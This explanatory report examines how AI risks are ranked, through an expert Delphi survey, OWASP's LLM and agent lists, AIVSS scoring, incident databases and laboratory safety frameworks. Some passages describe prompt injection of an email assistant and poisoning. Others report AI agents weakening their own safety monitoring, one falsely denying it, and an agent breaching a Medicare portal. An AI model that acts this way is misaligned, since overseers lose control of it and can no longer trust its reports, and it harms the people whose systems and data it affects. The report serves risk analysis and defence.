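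| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Experts who named it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | About 22% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | About 17% | 7% | Under 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
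| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | Under 21.6% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could contribute to mass harm, whether people or AI systems use them. "False information" covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate propaganda is a separate category.

The averages are too close to put these five in order. The 95% confidence interval for a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, about six percentage points either side of the estimate. Moving six percentage points from "substantial" (level 3) to "catastrophic" (level 5) raises the average severity by 0.06 × 2 = 0.12, more than twice the gap between first and fifth place. The interval for power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) is about as wide, and the one for false information (8.9% to 18.1%) is about three-quarters as wide.

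A few experts could also have changed the order. Seventy-one rated false information, and if four of them had moved their whole forecast up by one level, that risk's average would have risen by 4 ÷ 71 = 0.06, enough to tie with the top-ranked risks.

The columns to the right of the averages are more informative. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are among the worst risks on every measure there, so their high rank doesn't depend on one way of scoring. Competitive dynamics and false information stand out on only some measures. The measures aren't independent, because the same experts supplied all of them, but a risk that ranks near the top on every measure is a safer choice to address first than one that does so only on average severity.

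### With mitigations

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. With mitigations, the number fell to five: environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%), and the three risks that score badly on every measure. All 24 still had at least a 5% chance, and average severity fell by about half a point or less.

Competitive dynamics had the largest proportional drop, from about 17% to 7%. One participant thought there were simple ways to ease competition within the industry. For example, developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to police one another and set minimum standards. The participant was less sure about competition between countries.

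Saeri and colleagues give three possible reasons why the gravest risks fell most. They may be easier to reduce, work on them may already have begun, or they may have had further to fall. The study can't show which of these apply. It also can't show which mitigations the experts had in mind, because the researchers kept the description short to avoid steering the answers. One expert may have imagined better software testing, and another an international treaty.

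### When an average hides a catastrophe

The study's levels are ordinal, so averaging them can rank a much deadlier risk below a milder one. Two invented risks, with harm measured in deaths, show how this can happen.

| Risk | Forecast | Average severity | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% substantial | 1.00 × 3 = 3.0 | At most 99 |
| B | 80% minor, 20% catastrophic | (0.80 × 2) + (0.20 × 5) = 2.6 | More than 200,000 |

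Risk A ranks higher on average severity, even though risk B has over 2,000 times as many expected deaths. This happens because the average treats the step from "severe" to "catastrophic" as no bigger than the step from "negligible" to "minor".

The real results contain a milder version of this problem. The experts gave AI misalignment, in which AI systems act against people's goals or values, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. They gave false information a 12.8% chance but a higher average severity, so it ranked in the top five and misalignment did not.

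False information ranks so high because the experts expected it to do considerable harm short of a catastrophe. Without the catastrophic share, its average is (3.44 − 0.128 × 5) ÷ 0.872 = 3.21, compared with 3.09 for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts did, however, consider a catastrophe more likely from weapons and cyberattacks.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, an interactive chart of the results, sorts the risks by their chance of catastrophe by default. In that order, false information ranks seventh at best, so readers of the chart and readers of the press release can come away with different lists from the same survey. Sorting by catastrophe also ignores all deaths from outcomes below the catastrophe threshold. The chart can also show the full spread of forecasts for each risk, which is the best view for deciding between two risks.

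### Overreliance, eighth and twentieth

All 272 experts could also name up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks they did not feel qualified to rate. They chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, but only 26.8% named it, so nearly three-quarters left even this risk out of their top three. If every expert had named three risks and the choices had been spread evenly over the list, 12.5% would have named each risk.

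The concern and severity rankings differ most on overreliance (people trusting AI systems too much or becoming dependent on them), which ranked eighth for concern but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have reacted to prominent risks outside their own fields, or may have cared about something the severity scale did not measure.

The scale itself gives some support to the second explanation. One participant worried that people would gradually lose their critical judgement and find it very hard to recover once institutions depended on AI. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers that loss. An expert who considered it serious would have had to express it as deaths, lost money or damage to democracy, or else give it a low rating.

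The researchers could use the answers they already have to check whether the 111 people with expertise in overreliance named it as a top concern as often as everyone else did. If so, unfamiliarity with the subject would be a poor explanation, and the scale would be a likelier one.

### Who is exposed and who should act

Experts agreed more clearly about who is vulnerable to the risks and who should reduce them than about how the risks rank. They rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They gave most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered information, finance and national security the most exposed sectors.

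For these questions, the study defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median. Of the combinations of risk and group with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% met this standard, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The test's design doesn't explain this difference, because the test is stricter at the top of the scale, where only two possible ratings are within one point of the median instead of three.

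The researchers did not apply such a test to severity because the experts had given probabilities instead of single ratings. They report that experts disagreed most about how likely a catastrophe was. The experts behind a shared top five may therefore have made very different forecasts.

### Do the experts exaggerate?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They add that having experts rate only risks in their own field could increase this bias, because specialists may be especially concerned about the dangers they study. They chose specialists anyway because distinguishing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

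Exaggeration would make the probabilities too high, but it could change the order only if some groups exaggerated more than others. The researchers could have measured this by asking every participant to rate the same two or three risks and comparing the specialist groups' ratings.

Many of the study's 188 authors also took part as experts, so their defence of the method is partly a defence of their own answers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that the bank did not influence the data or their interpretation. A single interest is unlikely to have decided the ranking, because the study had so many contributors from different organisations.

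### Causes listed beside their effects

Some of the 24 categories cause others. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company rushed out a poorly tested model and criminals used it to shut down a power grid, an expert could count the damage under competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, or all four.

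Participants' comments show that they differed on whether a risk's rating should include harms that fall under other categories. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms. Another gave lack of transparency a low rating because its consequences belonged in other categories. The high rank of competitive dynamics probably depends on how many of its 68 raters reasoned like the first expert. If they had all reasoned like the second, it might have ranked much lower even if they were just as worried about competition.

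Saeri and colleagues reply that the categories had to be broad because the survey was already long. That is a good reason not to split them further, but the survey could still have included a sentence or two on where experts should count a harm that fits several categories.

The overlap also makes it impossible to calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be little more than the highest single figure, about 22%. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers warned against combining the probabilities.

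### The same harm without AI

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the study on an online forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might not have increased the risks, and experts might associate it with every danger because people are building it into nearly everything.

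This is a serious objection, and a participant raised a similar one during the study. Doctors use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and some versions overestimate it for certain groups, who are then less likely to receive a transplant. Suppose such a formula contributes to 100 deaths a year. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that many of those patients couldn't get, some of them would have died without the formula too. The participant didn't know whether to count all the deaths or only the additional ones.

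Some experts may have counted all the harm in which AI plays a part and others only the harm it adds, because the survey gave no rule. The choice matters most for old problems such as fraud, inequality and cyberattacks, where much of the damage would occur without AI, and least for misalignment, which couldn't happen without AI. Counting only the added harm might therefore move misalignment up the list. Researchers could test this by asking a new group for the chance of each catastrophe with and without AI, then ranking the risks by the difference.

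### No question about what works

Saeri and colleagues asked experts how dangerous each risk was, but not which measures would reduce it or what those measures would cost. The risks ranked as most dangerous may therefore not be the ones most worth working on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a grave risk that nobody can reduce might call for restrictions on deployment, while a moderate one might be cheap to fix. They propose a separate Delphi study of mitigations.

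Until somebody does that work, a laboratory can use the ranking to choose which risks to investigate, but not to decide how to divide its budget. Power centralisation, for example, does badly on every measure, but the researchers argue that safeguards built into AI models can't solve it, because it arises from the structure of the market. A competition regulator could probably do more about it than a laboratory's safety team.

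### What forecasters think

Forecasters have put the chance of an AI catastrophe much lower. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments, including one that Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, where estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. But a catastrophe in those tournaments meant about 800 million deaths, compared with one million deaths or $100 billion in the Delphi study.

The two sets of figures may not conflict. If catastrophes become rarer in proportion to the number of people they kill, a 21% chance of at least one million deaths implies a 21% ÷ 800 = 0.026% chance of at least 800 million, which is within the tournaments' range. Nobody knows whether that proportion holds for AI, and part of the 21% concerns money rather than deaths, so the calculation shows only that the gap between the figures doesn't prove either group wrong. There is a separate reason to suspect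 that the experts overestimated, since earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

Saeri and colleagues also say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, citing a Metaculus question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This agreement weakly supports the probabilities but doesn't support the order, because the 24 business-as-usual estimates all lie between about 5% and 22%, a range narrower than a factor of ten.

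The World Economic Forum's respondents put misinformation far above AI for severity over two years, but they were rating misinformation from every source, and their list combined nearly all of the other AI risks into a single entry. This makes their ranking hard to compare with that of the 272 experts.

A better check would be to give the same 24 definitions and scale to forecasters with good records and see whether they produce a similar order. The forecasters could also take account of what AI systems did in 2026, which the Delphi experts could not do because they finished their ratings in November 2025.

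Events will eventually provide some evidence too. The experts also estimated the probability of severe harm, such as hundreds of deaths or a loss of more than $100 million, and some risks may cause that much harm by September 2030 even if no catastrophe happens. To check those forecasts, somebody would have to record the deaths and losses in which AI played a part and assign them to risks, deciding, for example, whether an AI-assisted attack on a hospital belongs under weapons and cyberattacks or under dangerous capabilities.

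## What do existing AI flaw lists and incident databases record?

Checking the 272 experts' forecasts would require a record of the harm AI causes, but nobody keeps a complete one. Flaw lists describe ways an AI system can fail, while incident databases collect reports of apparent failures. Security specialists write most of the flaw lists and journalists supply most of the incident reports, so each kind of record best covers the harms its contributors are likely to notice.

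### A vote checked against 6,639 incidents

OWASP, which publishes the web application Top 10, has a separate list for applications built on large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. The third version came out in August 2026, and OWASP credits "hundreds of AI security experts" on its page.

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text that the model reads changes its behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
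| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals private data |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model or component from elsewhere is compromised |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody tampers with the model or the data it learns from |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge computing costs or overload the service |
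| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Convincing but wrong output misleads a person or another program |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions that the developer meant to hide |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document store that the model searches has a flaw |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program trusts the model's output without checking it |

Earlier versions of OWASP's list relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this version, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company, OWASP gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It built programs to sort the records by type, and 6,639 had enough detail to be sorted. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, because OWASP did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the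 vote.

Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the two sources differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. It rose only two places. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

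That explanation may well be right, but OWASP could use it for a low count on any entry that practitioners fear. The count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, or if prompt injections that leaked customer data were recorded as data leaks. OWASP could test its explanation by comparing how often injection succeeds against well-defended and poorly defended applications. If defences explain the low count, the difference should be large.

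An entry in a vulnerability database shows that somebody found a flaw, not that the flaw caused an incident that hurt anyone. So even the quarter of the ranking that is based on data is partly a count of discovered flaws. OWASP also changed its method between editions, so a change in rank, such as unbounded consumption's rise from tenth to sixth, is weak evidence that the danger grew.

### A list for agents

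An AI agent is a system that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or running programs, instead of only answering questions. In December 2025, OWASP released a list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). It describes contributions from hundreds of people and a review by a board of experts, but no vote count or formula, so the order is an expert judgement, like ECRI's.

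Sotiropoulos and his co-authors name a real example for six of the ten entries. For "rogue agents", ranked last, the example is an incident at Replit, whose agent writes software. An example proves that a failure can happen, which was worth establishing for such a new technology, but it doesn't help to decide whether the failure should rank third or ninth.

### Scoring agents with AIVSS

OWASP is also developing a severity score for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). In March, Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. An assessor starts with a flaw's CVSS score and rates the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten features, including how far it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers earlier sessions.

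Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's worked examples, an agent keeps an administrator's password from an earlier session. The flaw has a CVSS score of 8.7 and the ratings add up to 8, so the uplift is 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 1.01. The final score is 9.7 (critical) if the assessor judges the safeguards weak, 8.1 (high) if partial, and 6.5 (medium) if strong. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier for strong safeguards provisional and intends to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

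Unlike CVSS, AIVSS accounts for the same flaw mattering more in a system that can act on its own. When most of a score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises restricting what the agent can do, since repairing the original flaw would barely lower the risk.

But the formula raises nearly every score towards the top of the scale. If an agent gets full marks on all ten features and somebody has demonstrated the attack, even the most trivial flaw scores at least 9.7 before any allowance for safeguards. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4 and AIVSS scores from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated critical. OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal and that users should treat scores in the same band as equal, which sorts its ten examples into just two groups.

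Some of the uplift also counts factors that the CVSS score already includes. In the example of an agent tricked into misusing its tools, the agent's connections to other internal systems raise both the CVSS score and the uplift.

OWASP has ranked manipulation of an agent's goals in four different positions, under slightly different names, which shows how little a rank can mean when several ranking methods are in use.

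| Source | Position of goal manipulation |
|---|---|
| AIVSS list of ten core risks | Tenth |
| AIVSS worked examples | Lowest score (7.1) |
| Survey of AIVSS contributors, December 2025 | Among the top three |
| Top 10 for agents | First |

OWASP says it ordered the AIVSS list by expert-assessed severity, which is hard to reconcile with its own survey. The worked score for goal manipulation is low because OWASP chose a scenario in which an online assistant with no tools gradually starts giving inaccurate answers. Both the CVSS score and the uplift would have been higher for an agent with access to a bank account. The score therefore applies to that scenario, not to goal manipulation in general.

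### CVSS and attacks on language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS, SSVC and two other systems to 56 attacks on language models, eight from each of seven types. They had three language models score every attack, averaged the results and checked the models' reasoning themselves. They found that the scores varied little between attacks and concluded that existing systems suit AI poorly.

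Evasion attacks make small changes to a text so that a model misreads it. Five of the eight evasion attacks scored 7.5 on CVSS and three scored 5.9. Of the eight CVSS questions, only the one about attack complexity had answers that differed between the attacks. The same was true of attacks that extract private data from a model. CVSS separated prompt injection attacks better, with scores from 5.9 to 9.3, but SSVC put seven of those eight in its most urgent class.

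The attacks could have similar scores because they are about equally bad, not because the scoring system failed, and the study had no measure of harm to compare the scores with. Averaging three models' answers would also hide some variation. The models' reliability is uncertain too. On nine ordinary software flaws with official ratings, their answers matched the official ones in seven cases for CVSS but in only one for SSVC.

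Flaws in language models are also harder to score because the same attack may work on only some tries. For example, an email assistant might obey a hidden instruction to forward the user's contacts only 3% of the time. An attacker who sends 100 such emails has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries are independent, but an assessor might still rate the attack's complexity as "high" because it usually fails. CVSS has no field for a success rate, and for the evasion attacks, the choice between "low" and "high" complexity changed the score by 1.6 points.

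The developer may then update the model, and the success rate might fall to one in 1,000 or rise to one in ten even if nobody changes the code in the original report, whereas an ordinary software flaw stays the same until somebody repairs it. The harm also depends on how the agent is used. Having their contacts forwarded would embarrass most people but endanger a journalist with confidential sources. AIVSS partly accounts for differences in use by rating the agent's powers, but it has no field for how often an attack works.

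### Databases made from the news

Incident databases avoid these difficulties by recording events instead of flaws. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, with the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
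|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports that contributors submit, mostly news articles | Groups of news articles from a news intelligence platform |
| Who decides what enters | Human editors | Language models |
| Entry rule | An alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | An event in which AI leads to one of a set of harms, or (as a "hazard") plausibly could |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
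| Main counting problem | One entry can cover one victim or hundreds | One event can have several entries |

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort entries from the AI Incident Database into the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository and to rate how severe the harm was. This makes the entries easier to compare, but the tracker collects no incidents of its own, so it lacks any that are missing from the database. The OECD has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident. Governments could adopt it so that their records match, but someone would still have to report each incident.

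The OECD monitor is much larger partly because of duplicates. It groups articles about the same event into one incident only if they appear within four days, so a lawsuit or an anniversary piece months later can create a new entry. It also includes general articles about a danger. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

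The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because people edit it, but it depends on a small group of contributors. 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes one prolific contributor who stopped looking for articles about an incident when new articles added nothing or time ran out. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor guide to how much attention it received, let alone how serious it was.

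Editors' decisions can be inconsistent too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points to three recorded incidents that might not count as AI incidents under a different definition, and recommends regular audits of the databases.

### What the press leaves out

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up for the database and accepted as relevant. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each step has a better than even chance of being entered, but with a 50% chance per step, that falls to 1 in 64.

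A fatal crash involving a self-driving car easily gets into an incident database because the police attend, a regulator investigates and newspapers report it. A contrasting example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. None of those people has the resources to pursue a claim, and no journalist reports the problem. The lender eventually replaces the model, but nobody has formally named the problem by then.

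A third repository, AIAAIC, had 1,478 entries based on public news, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026). In an earlier version, 47% of incidents were in the United States and 5.9% in China, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. China has over four times as many people and uses AI heavily, so differences in language and press freedom probably explain much of the gap.

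Well-known companies attract more reports as well. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI's products may cause more harm than most, but they also have far more users, and journalists are more likely to name ChatGPT than an obscure rival. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) notes that most studies of AI in the news examine wealthy countries such as the US, the UK and Germany, so researchers know less about coverage elsewhere.

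### More harm, but less per conversation

Even a complete count of incidents could mislead, because it would rise as more people used AI. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm American users had with chatbots, and in how many of them the chatbot responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
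| Individual cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

The number of harmful responses rose by two-thirds, while their share fell by nearly half. Judging whether chatbots are getting safer requires the share, while deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire requires the number. The OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but they can't be used to decide either question.

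These rough estimates rely on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on OpenAI's own tests of how well its models respond. The researchers applied both figures to every company's chatbots. After allowing for the uncertainty, they gave a 59% probability that use rose while the rate of harm fell, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive. Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

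The same exercise shows why one entry should not simply count as one harm. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many harmful conversations the AI Incident Database's entries described. The estimate rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, and two general reports accounted for almost all of the increase.

### Who has to report, and who may read it

Mandatory reports could fill some of the gaps in press coverage, but few laws require them. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the rules as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks must report them to the EU's AI Office. No one is required to combine or publish the two sets of reports. The researchers say the definition of a serious incident leaves out many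 harms that most people would call serious.

California's law covers only a few developers of the most advanced models. They must report catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts these reports from public records requests, but the office must produce a yearly anonymised summary from 2027. A similar New York law takes effect that year. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

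Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more frankly, because their competitors and customers can't read the reports. But a regulator could then hold a good record of AI incidents while everyone else, including hospitals choosing an AI system, still relied on newspapers.

### Nineteen cases and a three-month silence

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show how much the public record depends on companies' decisions. By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The agents may have behaved worse in those two months, but OpenAI could equally have searched harder in that period or not finished reviewing later cases.

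It is also hard to tell from nineteen cases how often agents misbehave without knowing how many tasks they carried out. A ranking of companies by published cases would favor a rival that published nothing, because its count would be zero.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports the other case. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September. A database that relied on the press could not have included the breach before September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even if Australia had had a reporting law limited to catastrophes, it would probably not have covered a breach with minor effects.

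Companies can also disclose only the incidents they detect. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI caught both cases, but an agent that weakens monitoring may also remove the evidence needed to record the incident.

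### Which AI harms could be counted today?

What AI flaw lists and incident databases record depends on whether anyone other than the victim or the company has a reason to keep records, and whether anyone knows how much the system was used.

| Harm | Could it be counted now? |
|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Yes, where regulators require crash reports and companies publish the distance driven |
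| Flaws in AI software | Partly: vulnerability records exist, but rarely show how often an attack works or whom it hurt |
| Harmful chatbot responses about suicide | Roughly, from company figures; the resulting injuries and deaths, no |
| Sexual deepfakes made without consent | Yes, through surveys of the public, but not from incident reports |
| Wrong medical advice from chatbots | Not yet: ECRI ranked this hazard first without a count of injured patients |
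| AI-assisted cyberattacks and deepfake scams | No: attackers don't declare their use of AI, and failed attempts go unreported |
| Misbehaviour by agents inside AI companies | Only the cases that companies detect and choose to publish |
| Biased decisions about credit | Hardly at all, because applicants can't see how the model treated other people |

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams but concluded that the evidence could not establish a trend in either. This makes it harder to check the judgment of the 272 experts, who named AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern more often than any other risk. Biased credit decisions may be easier to measure than their place in the table suggests, if someone tests for them. For example, a regulator could send a bank's model 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in postcode, and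 count how often it approves one and refuses the other.

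## How could laboratories and regulators use a ranked registry of AI harms?

AI laboratories already choose which dangers to test their models for, but they don't rank them. Each company names a few kinds of severe harm, sets capability thresholds for them, and is supposed to add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have published such policies.

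A ranked registry could help with choices that thresholds don't settle, such as which hazard should get the next month of testing. But its makers would have to avoid the faults of older lists and, for some hazards, revise it much more often than once a year.

### How laboratories choose severe risks now

OpenAI publishes the most explicit test. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an AI capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

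1. Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow how close models are to causing that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it.

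The three areas that passed are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Five more are "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies but doesn't treat as ready to track. One of these is long-range autonomy, in which a model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

The criteria exclude many hazards before anyone compares their sizes. Wrong medical advice would probably fail the fourth criterion, because people could already find bad advice on websites in 2021. The second criterion favours hazards that have good tests, much as ECRI's preventability requirement favours hazards with known remedies.

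Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI that helps people with basic training make known weapons, and the other covers AI that could replace the rare experts able to design new ones. The remaining two thresholds concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. Anthropic uses "catastrophe" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats as an example but no number of deaths.

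Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff identify the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then define the minimum capability the model would need to do so. In April 2026, the company added a lower set of thresholds for risks that are significant but less than severe.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI specifies four "systemic" risks and asks developers to look for others. Developers can sign the code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with such rules, uses the same four risks.

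| Danger | OpenAI (*Preparedness Framework*) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part of loss of control |
| Misaligned or uncontrollable AI | Research only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people | No | No | Yes | Yes |

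The treatment of manipulation shows how much a list's contents depend on who draws it up. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but the 2025 version dropped it. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the 2025 changes, with some praising the clearer categories. OpenAI still assesses manipulation under its other framework, though it calls its approach exploratory.

The two OpenAI documents also set different thresholds for harm. The one written for regulators covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. An accident that killed 500 people would count there but not under the *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its threshold at thousands of people. So a hazard's absence from a laboratory's list is weak evidence that the hazard is small, even by that laboratory's own standards.

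### Which decisions need a ranking?

Thresholds suit decisions about whether to release a model. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer needs safeguards wherever that danger ranks. A ranking is more useful when a laboratory or regulator has to divide limited staff or money among several hazards, although different decisions need different rankings.

| Decision | What should come first |
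|---|---|
| A laboratory's testing budget | Hazards where a test result could change what the laboratory does |
| A regulator's inspections | Severe failures that are common among the companies it oversees |
| Research funding | Grave hazards that people understand poorly |
| Reporting rules | Harms that probably happen often but that nobody records |

A regulator deciding which harms reporting rules should cover first would put wrong medical advice near the top because nobody has counted the injured patients. A laboratory setting its testing budget might rank it much lower if it already tests medical answers every week and is unlikely to learn anything new from another test.

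People who manage long lists of dangers ask for help setting priorities. Koscinski and colleagues cite a survey of more than 600 cybersecurity professionals in which 63% said they could not act on the large number of alerts they received. Respondents wanted "a risk-based and prioritized list of actions", which is a request for instructions more than for scores.

Regulators also have reason to want a shared list because each company assesses its own risks on its own scale. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that its tests have missed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) compares that model with Google's own thresholds. A regulator who reads both can't tell which company's models pose the larger risk, or which hazard to inspect for next.

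A company can also reasonably conclude that its contribution to a danger is small. When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Suppose ten companies offer similar models, and criminals who lose access to one switch to another. Withdrawing any single model would prevent almost no harm, so each company could find its own risk acceptable while the total stayed large. A registry of total harm would show the regulator a problem that no company has a strong reason to solve alone.

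A ranked registry could also supply evidence companies already say they use. Google DeepMind takes into account "the historical incidence and severity of related events", and without a common record each company has to compile that history itself.

### Three hazards under three rules

The choice of rule matters even for a list of three harms: wrong medical advice from chatbots, an AI agent breaching an outside system, and AI help with a biological weapon.

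One rule multiplies the number of cases by their severity. Suppose, as before, that bad advice costs 10,000 patients a year two days of health each, or 20,000 days in total. Breaches include two prominent cases from 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) covers the aftermath of the other, at a company that hosts AI models. If each did damage equivalent to 1,000 lost days, breaches total 2,000. The third hazard, biological attacks that rely on AI, scores zero because none has been recorded, however many people such an attack could kill.

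The figure of 10,000 patients is invented, but medical advice would still rank first unless fewer than 1,000 patients were affected. A registry limited to real counts could not rank medical advice.

Another rule is to admit only confirmed events, as CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities does. Under this rule, the breaches qualify, but the biological weapon doesn't until after the first attack. Bad medical advice qualifies only if somebody can show that the advice, and not the illness, caused a patient's injury.

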